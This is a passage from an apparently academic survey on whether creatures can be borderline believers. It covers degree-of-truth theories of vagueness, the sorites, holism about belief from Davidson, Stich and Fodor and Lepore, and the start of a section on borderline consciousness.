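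That gap would exist even if all our concepts were exact, so it is not a special objection to vague belief. If Rayo assumes that we are thinkers, he can explain why our concept of belief doesn't settle whether some creatures have beliefs. Only an eliminativist is likely to object to that assumption.

Indecision may still be the wrong explanation if the vagueness lies in the creature's mind, not in our words or concepts. Fine notes that "Casanova believes that he has had many mistresses" may be a vague report of a precise belief or a precise report of a vague one. He makes a similar distinction about someone who presses a hand against his eyes and "sees stars". If "I see many stars" is a vague description of a precise experience, then by the law of excluded middle he either sees many stars or does not. If it is a precise description of a vague experience, Fine thinks that law should fail.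 If a trout's state of mind were itself vague, supervaluationists might have to give up even the statement that the trout either has beliefs or does not.

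## Degrees of truth

A supervaluationist says that "the baby has beliefs" and "the trout has beliefs" are both neither true nor false. *Degree theorists* instead give every statement a *degree of truth*, a number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). If "the baby has beliefs" is true to degree 0.5 and "the trout has beliefs" to degree 0.4, the baby and the trout are both borderline believers, but the baby is slightly closer to being a full believer. These numbers measure the degree to which each creature has beliefs, not how confident anyone is that it does.

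Most degree theorists calculate the degree of truth of a complex statement from the degrees of its parts. The usual rules come from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, whose system dates from the 1920s, according to *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness* (Marra 2013). Let a and b be the degrees of truth of statements A and B.

| Statement | Degree | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
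| Not A | 1 − a | The trout has no beliefs. | 0.6 |
| A and B | The smaller of a and b | The baby and the trout both have beliefs. | 0.4 |
| A or B | The larger of a and b | The baby or the trout has beliefs. | 0.5 |
| If A, then B | 1 if b is at least a, otherwise 1 − (a − b) | If the trout has beliefs, so does the baby. | 1 |
| | | If the baby has beliefs, so does the trout. | 0.9 |

An "if" statement is completely true unless its second part is less true than its first. In that case, the statement falls short of complete truth by the difference between the two.

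To have beliefs is to believe this, or that, or something else. Under the standard rules, an "or" statement is as true as its truest part, so a creature has beliefs to the highest degree to which it believes any one thing. Juliet's clear beliefs make her a full believer, even if she believes in racial equality only to degree 0.5. The result for the rat with two borderline states differs from the supervaluationists' result. If the rat believes each of two things to degree 0.5 and nothing else, it has beliefs only to degree 0.5. Believing any larger finite number of things only to degree 0.5 would not make it a full believer either.

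### The sorites with numbers

Suppose a series of creatures runs from creature 0, an adult human, to creature 100, a single-celled organism, and creature n has beliefs to degree 1 − n/100. The degree falls by 0.01 at each step, so each of the 100 conditionals "if creature n has beliefs, so does creature n + 1" is true to degree 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

If A is true to degree a, and "if A, then B" is true to degree c, it follows only that B is true to at least degree a + c − 1. Each use of modus ponens can therefore lower the degree of truth by up to 0.01, and in this series each use lowers it by the full 0.01.

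| Steps taken | Statement reached | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Creature 0 has beliefs. | 1 |
| 1 | Creature 1 has beliefs. | 0.99 |
| 2 | Creature 2 has beliefs. | 0.98 |
| 50 | Creature 50 has beliefs. | 0.5 |
| 99 | Creature 99 has beliefs. | 0.01 |
| 100 | Creature 100 has beliefs. | 0 |

Each step looks acceptable because 0.99 is very nearly 1, and in an argument of two or three steps the loss would hardly matter. Over 100 steps, the losses of 0.01 add up to 1. The tolerance premise is only as true as its least true instance, so it also has degree 0.99. This nearly true premise can lead to a completely false conclusion because the argument relies on it 100 times.

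The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that whether this makes the argument invalid depends on what "valid" means. If a valid argument is one whose completely true premises would guarantee a completely true conclusion, the argument is valid, but its conditionals are not completely true. Kenton Machina proposed in 1976 that a valid argument's conclusion must be at least as true as its least true premise. Under that definition, the argument fails at the second step, which goes from two premises of degree 0.99 to a conclusion of degree 0.98.

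The degree theorist can also reject the proof that there is a last believer. That proof assumes that each creature either has beliefs or does not, and for creature 50 this is only half true. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, counts this as an advantage. He says that deriving a contradiction from a statement shows that it is not completely true, but not that it is completely false. Still, "some creature has beliefs and the next has none" is true to degree 0.5, which is more than opponents of sharp boundaries would like.

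The philosopher N. J. J. Smith has a different explanation of why the steps are tempting. In a review of Smith's book *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, Fermüller (2010) sets out its central principle, Closeness. Under Closeness, if two creatures are very similar in the ways that matter to belief, then the statements that they have beliefs are very similar in respect of truth. Under Tolerance, the statements are *exactly* alike in respect of truth, and only this stronger principle leads to the conclusion that cells have beliefs. Smith thinks people who accept Closeness often act as if they accepted Tolerance, since a very small difference can usually be ignored.

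Smith needs this explanation because he wants to keep classical logic. He counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is at least half true whenever its premises are all more than half true. This yields the classically valid arguments, but Fermüller points out that it fails to do so if the language contains Łukasiewicz's "if". One can instead read "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", as in classical logic, but then the conditional linking creature 50 to creature 51 is true only to degree 0.5, and one can no longer say that every step is almost true.

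### A match for graded accounts of belief

Dispositional accounts and Dennett's account both base belief on something that comes in degrees, and on degree theory the truth of "it has beliefs" can rise with it. A degree theorist can also read Dennett's remark that a processor "sorta" understands addition literally, as true to a low degree. The theory also suits gradualists, who can say that each day of the woman's infancy made it only slightly truer that she had beliefs.

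A graded basis does not prove that truth comes in degrees, however. One woman may be taller than another although both are completely tall. Epistemicists and supervaluationists can accept the same graded basis. Degree theory also doesn't guarantee that beliefs arrive gradually. If a baby's abilities changed suddenly one night, the degree could jump. (A single figure also assumes that memory, learning and reasoning combine into one score, which is a further difficulty.)

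### Half true and half likely

A degree of truth of 0.5 is easy to confuse with a probability of one half. Suppose an observer knows everything relevant about the baby, including that she has beliefs to degree 0.5. Next to the baby is a covered stretcher. A fair coin toss determined whether it holds a sleeping woman, who is a full believer, or a shop dummy, which has no beliefs.

| | The baby | Whatever is on the stretcher |
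|---|---|---|
| How true is "it has beliefs"? | 0.5 | Either 1 or 0 |
| Would more information help? | No | Yes, lift the cover |
| "It has beliefs or it does not" | True to degree 0.5 | Certainly true |
| "It has beliefs and it does not" | True to degree 0.5 | Certainly false |
| "Both have beliefs", said of two such cases | True to degree 0.5 | Probability 0.25, if there were two separate tosses |

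About 50 of 100 such stretchers would hold a full believer, but none of 100 such babies would be one. It could be worth paying to lift a stretcher's cover, but there is nothing left to find out about the baby. The probability that two statements are both true also depends on how they are related. If a single coin toss decided what two stretchers held, the probability that both held women would be 0.5. On the standard rules for degrees of truth, the degree to which "A and B" is true depends only on the degrees of A and B.

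### One kind of confidence or two

Smith thinks one kind of confidence can cover both cases. He proposes that a person's degree of belief in a statement should be its *expected truth value*, the average of the degrees of truth it might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In symbols, c(S) = Σ P(w) × S(w), where P(w) is the probability she gives to possibility w, and S(w) is how true S would be if w were the case.

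Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 0.8 chance that octopuses have memories good enough to make them believers to degree 0.7, and a 0.2 chance that their memories are worse and make them believers only to degree 0.2. Her confidence that octopuses have beliefs should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. This formula would give an ordinary probability if she knew that octopuses were either full believers or non-believers, and the degree of truth if she knew everything about them.

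Smith therefore recommends a confidence of 0.5 both that the baby has beliefs and that whatever is on the stretcher does. The two cases still differ for the observer, who should be certain that the thing on the stretcher either has beliefs or does not, but only half confident of this about the baby. Smith argues for a single figure on the grounds that degrees of belief are tendencies to act and a person does only one thing at a time; someone who meets a dog that may be dangerous, for example, cannot both edge away and run.

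Keefe objects that this makes confidence too objective. Two zoologists might know everything about a trout, yet one might be more willing than the other to call things believers. We would naturally say she is more confident that the trout has beliefs. Smith's formula assigns them the same confidence, because neither is uncertain about the facts and the claim that the trout has beliefs has only one degree of truth. Smith could answer that his formula describes how confident they ought to be, so at least one of them is mistaken.

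That answer does not address Keefe's other complaint, that the figure is a poor guide to action. She borrows an example from Dorothy Edgington. Someone who wants coffee may have no desire to drink a mixture halfway between coffee and tea, and may not become keener as the mixture gets closer to coffee. Smith thinks it irrational to place an ordinary bet on a borderline statement, since nobody could settle it, whereas a bet at even odds on the stretcher is reasonable. The observer has to know where a confidence of 0.5 came from to know how to act on it. Keefe concludes that no single attitude to borderline cases is the right one. Faced with the baby, an observer might half believe that she has beliefs, decline to answer, or say "sort of", and a theory of vagueness need not include a choice between these responses.

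Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book, shows that degree theorists too can choose between two accounts of how someone who knew everything would judge a borderline case. She might have a steady confidence of 0.5 that the baby has beliefs, or she might be disposed to judge half the time that it does and half the time that it doesn't. The numbers and the rules for combining them would be the same on either account.

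### Schiffer's ambivalence

Stephen Schiffer argues that there are two kinds of partial belief. *Standard partial belief* is ordinary uncertainty, such as being fairly sure that one's glasses are at the office. *Vagueness-related partial belief* is a kind of ambivalence in which a person feels pulled both ways but doesn't think she is missing any information. In *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, Wright (2006) considers a parade of ever shorter soldiers and observes that it would be odd to call the later ones less *likely* to be tall.

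The two kinds also combine differently. MacFarlane illustrates this with two coins. If each has a 0.5 chance of landing the right way up, one should believe to degree 0.25 that both will. But suppose one coin is borderline shiny and the other borderline old, and someone half believes each claim. It does not seem irrational for her to half believe that the first is shiny and the second old. In the same way, if a baby is a borderline case of both having beliefs and having reddish hair, an observer could half believe that the baby has both.

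Wright thinks that if Schiffer is right, epistemicists have a problem. If borderline cases are a matter of ignorance, as epistemicists hold, people should be less confident in two borderline claims together than in either alone, just as they are with the coin tosses. The test needs two unrelated vague words, since two babies at exactly the same stage would fall on the same side of a hidden boundary. An epistemicist could also reply that people are bad at judging combined risks.

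On Schiffer's account, the observer divides her confidence into four parts that must add up to 1: a standard and a vagueness-related belief that the creature has beliefs, and a standard and a vagueness-related belief that it has none. For the stretcher, both standard parts are 0.5 and both vagueness-related parts are 0. For the baby, the standard parts are 0 and the vagueness-related parts are 0.5. This account represents the difference between the cases directly, whereas Smith has to derive it from the observer's attitudes to more complex statements.

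MacFarlane finds the idea of two dimensions compelling but thinks Schiffer has not supplied workable rules. He imagines someone who is unsure how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is, and uses Schiffer's method to calculate the four parts for "Frank is bald and Mary is tall". The results, 0.06, 0.44, 0.26 and 0.21, add up to 0.97 rather than 1. So an observer can follow MacFarlane in keeping ambivalence and uncertainty apart without yet having a reliable way to calculate with both.

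Schiffer also wants to *define* a borderline case as one that can produce this ambivalence in someone well placed to judge. Wright poses a dilemma for this definition. If our concept of belief makes us ambivalent about the baby, then some feature of the concept explains the ambivalence, and vagueness really consists in that feature. If the concept does not explain it, the same ambivalence could arise about any question. A neurological disorder might make someone ambivalent in this way about whether it will snow tomorrow, but that would not make snow tomorrow a borderline case.

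### Half-true contradictions

By the standard rules, "the baby has beliefs and she does not" is true to degree 0.5. Williams finds it implausible that a contradiction could deserve any confidence, and he thinks this is a particular problem for Smith. Smith's logic classes the statement as a contradiction and "she has beliefs or she does not" as a logical truth, yet he recommends a confidence of 0.5 in both, so his logic would give no guidance on what to believe.

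People sometimes say "she does and she doesn't", and a degree theorist can take this as evidence for the rules. But someone who says this about a baby may mean that the baby has beliefs in one sense or respect but not in another, which is not a contradiction.

Another reply is to change the rule for "and". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes a stronger "and". If the two halves of a sentence are true to degrees a and b, the whole is true to degree a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. This makes the contradiction completely false, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. It also reduces "some creature has beliefs and the next has none" from 0.5 to 0.01. But if each half is true to degree 0.5, it also makes "the baby has beliefs and her hair is reddish" completely false, and even "she has beliefs and she has beliefs". Degree theorists could use both kinds of "and", but they would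 have to explain how a speaker chooses between them.

No such change helps with an example of Keefe's that MacFarlane turns against Schiffer, and which applies equally to degrees of truth. Adapted to belief, it compares two statements:

- The trout has beliefs and the baby has beliefs.
- The trout has beliefs and the baby does not.

The baby is a better candidate for having beliefs than the trout, so the second statement, that the trout has beliefs and the baby doesn't, ought to be completely false. But "the baby has beliefs" and "the baby does not" both have degree 0.5, so any rule that uses only the degrees of the two halves must give both statements the same value. The standard rule gives them 0.4. This is a more serious problem than the half-true contradiction, because hardly anyone would assert the second statement.

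Williams recommends giving up such rules and measuring a sentence's degree of truth by the admissible precisifications on which it is true. In the earlier example with three standards for belief, the baby met two and the trout met one. If the standards count equally, "the baby has beliefs" is true to degree 2/3 and "the trout has beliefs" to degree 1/3. "Both have beliefs" gets 1/3, and "the trout has beliefs and the baby does not" gets 0, as it should. Contradictions also get 0. The drawback is that "some creature is the last believer" becomes completely true again.

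### 0.62 or 0.63

If a degree theorist says that an octopus has beliefs to degree 0.62, we can ask what makes it 0.62 and not 0.63. Marra traces this complaint through several writers, including Susan Haack, who objected in 1979 that fuzzy logic "imposes artificial precision", and Smith himself, who accepts that it is a real problem. If the way people use "has beliefs" is too rough to fix one boundary, it seems even less able to fix an exact number for every creature. There is also a sharp line in the series of 101 creatures, because it is completely true that creature 0 has beliefs but not completely true that creature 1 does.

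One answer is that a logic of degrees only has to provide rules for reasoning with degrees, not the degrees themselves. Marra agrees that the logic alone does not assign a degree to any particular statement. But someone who adds that the octopus is a believer to degree 0.62 has made a factual claim, and we can again ask what makes it true. The exact figures also affect whether other statements are completely true. By Łukasiewicz's rules, "the baby has beliefs if and only if she does not" is completely true if her degree is exactly 0.5, but true only to degree 0.98 if it is 0.49.

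Perhaps only the order of the degrees matters, and we need only say that the baby is closer to having beliefs than the trout. The encyclopedia describes a system of this kind, Gödel–Dummett logic, in which "if A, then B" has the same degree of truth as B whenever B is less true than A. But the explanation of the sorites is then lost, because "If creature 98 has beliefs, so does creature 99" would be true only to degree 0.01, although it looks as acceptable as any other step. Explaining why all the steps look alike requires the size of the differences between degrees as well as their order.

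Smith answers that many assignments of degrees are acceptable and none is uniquely correct. The octopus might get 0.62 on one and 0.63 on another. This removes the arbitrary number by borrowing the supervaluationist's main idea, and it raises the same question about which assignments are acceptable. Smith still has a reason to want degrees, because each acceptable assignment changes smoothly along the series, whereas each of the supervaluationist's precisifications drops suddenly from believer to non-believer.

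The alternative is to accept exact degrees that nobody can know. In *Papers*, MacFarlane summarises a 2010 article in which he combines degrees of truth with a form of epistemicism. An observer could then be ambivalent about whether the octopus has beliefs, because it has them only to a degree, and also uncertain what that degree is. The hidden fact would be less significant than a hidden last believer, since crossing from 0.63 to 0.62 changes very little. But the combined view shares epistemicism's difficulty in explaining how the use of words could fix anything so exact.

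## Whether a creature can have only a few beliefs

Degree theorists usually assess a creature's beliefs one at a time, but they may not be separable. *Holism about belief* is the view that a creature can have one belief only if it has many related ones. If holism is right, nothing has ever had just one or two beliefs, and it can seem that every believer must have gone from having none to having many all at once.

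Donald Davidson, the best-known defender of holism, argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it can interpret someone else's speech. Many readers were not persuaded, and he tried again in "Rational Animals" (1982) and "The Emergence of Thought" (1997), both collected in his *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001).

### Why one belief might need others

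Davidson's main example comes from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog misses this and stands barking at the foot of the oak. Malcolm thought that anyone watching could rightly say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson asks what exactly the dog thinks. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person who doesn't know how old the trees are can believe that a cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight. It is hard to see what would make one description right for the dog and the other wrong. Davidson argues that even if we say only that the dog believes, *of* that tree, that the cat went up it, the dog must still think of the tree in some way. If it thinks of it as a tree, it needs general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow,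 need water and can burn. He gives no fixed list of these beliefs, but he thinks a creature with none of them could not have a belief about a tree.

Davidson thinks the dog could tell trees from other things and still lack the concept of a tree. Mice are very good at telling cats from lions and snakes, but for Davidson a creature has the concept of a cat only if it can make sense of mistaking something else for a cat. Beliefs are also logically related. If a woman said that the cat was up the oak but denied that there was anything in the oak, we would no longer know what she believed. A believer must therefore have many beliefs, and they must be mostly consistent. People do contradict themselves, but Davidson thinks they can do so only against a background of consistent beliefs.

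This argument uses a claim about how we identify beliefs to support a claim about what beliefs are. An opponent can agree that we cannot describe the dog's belief without mentioning many others, and conclude only that our descriptions suit dogs badly. (Someone who can describe a smell only by comparing it to other smells could still smell it if there were no others.) Davidson rejects this because he thinks a belief's relations to other beliefs are part of what makes it the belief it is. Holists and their critics disagree mainly about whether he is right.

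### From many beliefs to language

To reach the conclusion that only speakers have beliefs, Davidson adds two steps. The whole argument is:

1. A creature that has one belief has many.
2. A creature with many beliefs can be surprised.
3. To be surprised, a creature must have the concept of belief.
4. Only a creature with a language has the concept of belief.
5. Therefore only creatures with a language have beliefs.

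Davidson's example of surprise is a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. Besides changing his mind about the coin, the man notices that his earlier belief was false, and this is a belief about a belief. Davidson distinguishes surprise from being startled, which requires no such thought. Having the concept of belief involves understanding that things may not be as one believes, and he thinks creatures come to understand this by talking to one another about a world they share. He compares this to judging distance. Someone who could never move from one spot would know the direction of a distant object but would need to see it from a second place to work out how far away it was. Two speakers who respond to the same object are like the two places.

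Davidson admits that he does not know how to show that language is the *only* source of the idea of objective truth, and he offers the comparison with distance in place of a proof. Line 3 is true if "surprise" means noticing one's own mistake, but then line 2 becomes doubtful, because a creature might have hundreds of beliefs and drop each one when it proved false, without ever thinking about the beliefs themselves.

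The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined a case that tests this. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and never meets another creature. He heats a piece of metal and finds that it will not bend, although other metals have. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss concludes that Arthur has reflected on his beliefs without having any language. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and reflects on them. Davidson therefore has to deny either that Arthur is surprised or that such a creature is possible, and neither denial is easy to support without assuming that thought needs language.

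Holism is only line 1 of the argument. Someone can accept that beliefs come in groups and still think that dogs have them. Even the full argument would not show that belief begins at a sharp point, because children learn to talk gradually. Davidson accepts this, at least in principle. Right after claiming that one belief requires many, he writes, "This does not mean that there are not borderline cases." He adds only that holism makes the difference between having some beliefs and having none a dramatic one.

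### No words for what lies between

In "The Emergence of Thought", Davidson says that we have ways of describing mindless nature and ways of describing thought, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between". He argues that beliefs cannot appear one by one, because each gets its content from others. Intentional action cannot come before belief and desire either, because an intentional action is one that beliefs and desires explain. So we cannot list mental features in the order in which they emerged. A physicist could in principle describe every stage, but Davidson thinks that no rule connects physical descriptions with mental ones.

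Davidson's example is babies. If a mouse had the right vocal cords, a trainer could teach it to say "cheese", but the word would mean nothing to the mouse. Babies say their first words in much the same way, and if they did not, they would never learn to talk. A baby who says "cheese" is doing more than making sounds but less than asking for cheese. Davidson said he was glad not to be a developmental psychologist, a remark that Rakoczy (2010), a developmental psychologist, used as the epigraph to a paper on how thinking and speaking develop.

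In *Davidson's Challenge*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill argues that psychologists can't fill the gap just by inventing words. The ideas about minds in both common sense and psychological theory developed to fit adults, so describing a baby who neither clearly knows something nor clearly fails to know it will take new concepts. Pérez blames Davidson's notion of thought, which she finds suitable for questions about knowledge but not for explaining how thought emerged. She looks instead for continuities between thought before language and thought with it.

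Davidson's remark fits well with the claim that some creatures are borderline believers but does not prove it. We might also lack the words if there were a sharp boundary nobody had found, or if babies had states of a different kind that were clearly not beliefs.

### Many beliefs without a first moment

The claim that beliefs come only in large groups is easily confused with the claims that a creature's first beliefs arrive all at once and that they arrive at an exact moment, but it does not imply either of them. A forest consists of many trees, yet when trees slowly spread over a field, the forest does not appear all at once, and nobody expects to find the exact moment when the field became a forest.

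Suppose a child acquires one new state a day that might count as a belief, and these states are all linked in the way holists require. Davidson says only that one or two such states would be too few for any of them to be a belief. If 20, 50 and 100 are all reasonable minimums, she has the following numbers of beliefs.

| Day | If beliefs require 20 linked states | If they require 50 | If they require 100 |
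|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 99 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In every column the number of beliefs jumps from zero to the whole group, although the child never changes by more than one state a day. The jump comes from the rule for counting. If nothing settles which rule is correct, she is a borderline believer from day 20 to day 99. An epistemicist would say that one unknown rule is correct, so she gained all her first beliefs on a single day, even though she gained at most one new state that day. A degree theorist could say that on day 40 each of her 40 states is a belief to degree 0.4, and that this degree rises for all of them as she gains more states.

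Ludwig Wittgenstein gives a picture of this last kind in *On Certainty*, notes he wrote shortly before his death in 1951. He says that when we first begin to believe anything, we believe a whole system of propositions, not a single one. He adds in brackets, "Light dawns gradually over the whole." At daybreak the furniture in a room becomes visible all together, but gradually, with no first moment at which one can see it. Wittgenstein gives no argument here, and an epistemicist could insist that dawn has an exact beginning too. But his image shows that one can accept holism and still think that beliefs begin gradually. Children probably acquire beliefs less evenly than this, since they learn about toys long before they learn about money.

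It may also be vague how closely a creature's states must be connected to count as beliefs. A monkey might draw good conclusions about which monkeys outrank which, but be unable to reason that way about food. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that animals can have reasons tied to particular contexts. She describes these reasons as an "archipelago" because they make sense within each context but don't connect across contexts. People's knowledge has such gaps too, but fewer. Hurley's animals have no beliefs if beliefs require a single connected network, but they have some if good connections within one context are enough. Many animals are in between, with a few weak links across contexts.

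### Mrs. T forgets

One can also run the series in reverse by taking beliefs away. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes a woman he calls Mrs. T, who worked for his family when he was a child. As a young woman she had followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. At first she forgot recent events and where she had left her knitting. Later she could not remember how the Senate differed from the House, what a president did or who George Washington was. A few weeks before her death, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated. But she did not know what an assassination was or whether McKinley was alive or dead, and when Stich asked whether she herself had died, she could not remember what dying was.

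Stich simplifies the case by supposing that Mrs. T lost only memories and could reason as well as ever. He then asks whether, near the end, she believed that McKinley was assassinated. Almost everyone he asked said no.

To turn this into a sorites argument, suppose that she lost 1,000 related beliefs, one a day. She clearly believed that McKinley was assassinated on the first day and clearly did not on the last. It is hard to accept that forgetting one more fact, such as which city he was visiting, could have ended that belief. Forgetting that assassinated people die would matter more, but she might lose her grasp of even that gradually, if for a time she could still work it out with help.

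Theories of what gives a belief its content differ on when she lost this belief. The table assumes she forgot a recent Senate race first, then what an assassination is, and finally what death is.

| What fixes the content of her belief | After the Senate race | After assassination | After death |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state would cause if she had other beliefs to combine it with | She still has it | She still has it | She still has it |
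| Every related belief she has | Already a different belief | Different | Different |
| A few essential beliefs, such as that assassinated people die | She still has it | Lost | Lost |
| Many related beliefs, with no fixed list | She still has it | Unclear | Lost |
| Its similarity to the belief we would express in the same words | Very similar | Less similar | Usually too different |

Stich argues against the theory in the top row. On this theory, the state behind Mrs. T's words is still the same belief, because it would lead to all the old conclusions if someone restored her other memories. So the theory puts no boundary in this series, but only because it implies that she still has the belief at the end, which hardly anyone accepts. The theory also faces a sorites of its own. Stich imagines nine men, Dave 1 to Dave 9, who draw inferences less and less normally, with no obvious point at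 which their states stop having the right effects.

If every related belief matters equally, Mrs. T lost her old belief about McKinley as soon as she forgot anything relevant. This makes the boundary sharp but puts it in an absurd place. It would also mean that two historians who disagreed about one detail of the assassination could not both believe that it happened. Requiring only a short list of essential beliefs puts the boundary somewhere more sensible, but someone has to explain why those beliefs are on the list.

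Stich's own account, in *A Content Theory of Belief*, is in the bottom row. On this account, saying that Mrs. T believes McKinley was assassinated means roughly that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely that he was. Two beliefs can be similar in their causes and effects, in the other beliefs around them, and in what they are about. Similarity comes in degrees, so Stich concludes that her belief became less and less the belief that McKinley was assassinated, with no point at which it stopped being that belief.

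Which similarities matter depends on the context. Stich imagines telling Mrs. T, near the end, that someone is giving her husband painful electric shocks, and that to stop them she must press a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he was not. She rushes to the red button, and Stich finds it almost impossible not to say that she does so because she believes McKinley was assassinated. But she may believe only that the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" is true, as someone who knows no Finnish might believe a Finnish sentence is true because a friend says so. She could then choose the right button without understanding the sentence.

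Stich relied on asking people informally. Hewson's experiments found that the everyday notion of belief is "narrow", meaning that it depends on what goes on inside a person, not on the outside factors that Stich included. This is evidence against the importance he gave to what a belief is about. It is less clearly a problem for his claims about Mrs. T, because her forgetting took place entirely inside her head.

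### From one lost belief to none at all

Mrs. T remained a clear believer throughout, since even near the end she knew that someone was asking her questions. To get a series that ends without beliefs, we have to suppose that she also lost everything else to the illness, until she could only repeat that McKinley was assassinated.

Stich imagines Paul, a man alive today who somehow has in his head a single sentence from a scientific theory that nobody will invent for centuries. The sentence sometimes leads him to say it aloud but otherwise has almost no effect on him. Stich thinks this state is hardly a belief at all by common-sense standards. A holist would say the same of the last state left to Mrs. T. On that view, she would then have no beliefs, and at some earlier stages it would be unclear whether she had any. On the theory in the top row of the table, she could have exactly one belief.

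We can also imagine giving Paul the rest of the theory one sentence at a time. Stich thinks there is no point at which Paul would first share the scientists' belief, just as there is no exact amount of physics that his young son must learn before he believes that E = mc². The context matters here too. The producers of a quiz show might say that a little girl knows what E equals, although her physics teacher would deny that she believes that E = mc².

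Davidson held that if we could not translate what some people said or say what they believed, we would have no grounds for thinking that they had beliefs. Against this, Stich describes another series, a line of people that begins with us, in which each person differs from the next in only one belief. The person at the far end has a full set of beliefs, uses them successfully, and thinks in a way that no English sentence could express. It would be odd to say that somewhere along the line people no longer have beliefs, just because they are too different from us. This is a good objection to making belief depend on whether *we* can interpret someone, but it does not count against holism, because everyone in the line has as many connected beliefs as we do.

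### Fodor and Lepore's reply to holism

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the case for holism in their 1992 book *Holism*. The first premise of the argument they examined is that some of a person's other beliefs are essential to what a given belief is about. The second is that there is no principled way to separate the essential beliefs from the rest, as W. V. Quine had argued in rejecting the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The conclusion is that all the person's beliefs are essential.

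Fodor and Lepore answer that if Quine is right, perhaps *none* of the others is essential. They also find the starting point ambiguous. Even if nobody can believe that McKinley was assassinated without having some other beliefs, it does not follow that everyone who believes it must share any particular one of them. Likewise, nobody can be a member of a committee alone, but there is no particular person with whom every committee member has to serve.

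The last step of the argument also looks like the step that causes trouble in a sorites argument. We cannot draw a principled line between people who are bald and people who aren't, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. A holist can say that some of Mrs. T's beliefs clearly mattered to her belief about McKinley and others clearly did not, with no sharp line between them.

These objections are strongest against the extreme view that every related belief counts. They are weaker against Davidson, who never claimed that there was a fixed list of required beliefs, though he still has to show that having one belief requires having others. Fodor and Lepore have another objection that applies to Stich. If two beliefs are similar because similar beliefs surround them, we must first compare the surrounding beliefs, which means comparing the beliefs around *them*, and so on. Eventually we need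 to know that two people believe exactly the same thing. Stich can reply that he also compares what beliefs cause and what they are about, but he has to explain how to make those comparisons without relying on sameness of content.

Fodor held that a concept gets its content from a causal connection with the things it is about, whatever else the thinker believes. On this view, a creature could have just one belief. But the creature need not start to have that belief at a precise moment. Fodor also held that a state is a belief only if it interacts in the right way with perception, desire and action, and a young animal's state might come to do so gradually.

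### Proposals about the middle

Several philosophers have tried to describe what Davidson said we had no words for. Some propose that certain creatures have states that are partly beliefs. Others propose that these creatures have states of a different kind that are clearly not beliefs, just as an amber traffic light comes between red and green but is not a borderline case of either.

Starzak and Newen hold that states can be more or less like beliefs. They reject the argument that a dog believes nothing if we cannot say exactly what it believes, because we would then be holding dogs to a stricter standard than people, whose beliefs we also describe only roughly. Stich invents the word "furrel" for everything a dog called Fido would treat as a squirrel, including a convincing mechanical one. We can still say that Fido believes there is a squirrel up the tree, as long as nobody takes "squirrel"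 to imply all that it would for a zoologist.

Starzak and Newen hold that a state is more like a belief the less it is tied to a particular trigger and a particular response. The philosopher Ruth Millikan describes states that both register a situation and direct the animal to act on it, so that seeing danger and preparing to flee are a single state. A belief that there is a hawk overhead can instead lead to hiding, watching or warning others, depending on what else the creature believes and wants. Starzak and Newen find it more plausible that evolution gradually separated registering a situation from directing a response than that states are always either completely tied to a response or completely free of it. They do not settle how much separation is enough for a belief. Davidson would not accept a rough description of what the dog believes, because he doubts that the dog has any beliefs.

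Dorit Bar-On looks for an intermediate stage in communication. When a dog cowers before a bigger dog, others can see that it is afraid, how afraid it is, what it is afraid of and that it is about to slink away. The dog shows them this without intending them to recognise what it means. She thinks that such *expressive communication* is more than a reflex but less than speech, and so could have come before language. Davidson thought that shared reactions, such as monkeys' different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and lions, had to exist before there could be thought, but he denied that the monkeys had beliefs. Bar-On's account makes the stage before language richer than he allowed. It leaves open how fear *of* the bigger dog could develop into a belief *that* the bigger dog is dangerous, and whether any animal is partway there.

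Hutto and Satne (2018), in *Demystifying Davidson*, find a tension in Davidson's work between setting thought apart from the rest of nature and trying to find a place for it there. They hope to resolve it with the idea that a simple mind can be directed at things without representing them as being any particular way. A frog that snaps at a fly is responding to the fly, but it has no mental state that is true or false. Content, and with it belief, comes only with social practices in which people make claims and correct one another. Davidson can then describe an earlier stage without mentioning beliefs, so he no longer has to picture thought as emerging from mere physics. The remaining difficulty is the step from directedness to content, which may be gradual even though it can seem that a state must either have content or lack it. A child takes months to learn to make claims and accept corrections,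 and for some of that time it may be unclear whether "dog!" is a claim that she could get wrong or just something she does when she sees a dog.

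## Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

A child can learn gradually to make claims and accept corrections, but many philosophers think that consciousness cannot begin gradually. A creature or state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, something it is like to be that creature or to be in that state. There is something it is like to feel a pinch, see red or dream, but nothing it is like to know who was president in 2010 while thinking about something else. Some philosophers hold that only conscious creatures have beliefs, so a sharp boundary for consciousness might matter to belief as well.

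### Dim experience and borderline experience

In a case of *borderline consciousness*, it would be neither determinately true nor determinately false that someone was having any experience at all. This is different from having a dim or confused experience. A woman waking from a deep sleep may not know for a moment where she is, and may hear the voices in the next room only as a murmur, but she is definitely having an experience.

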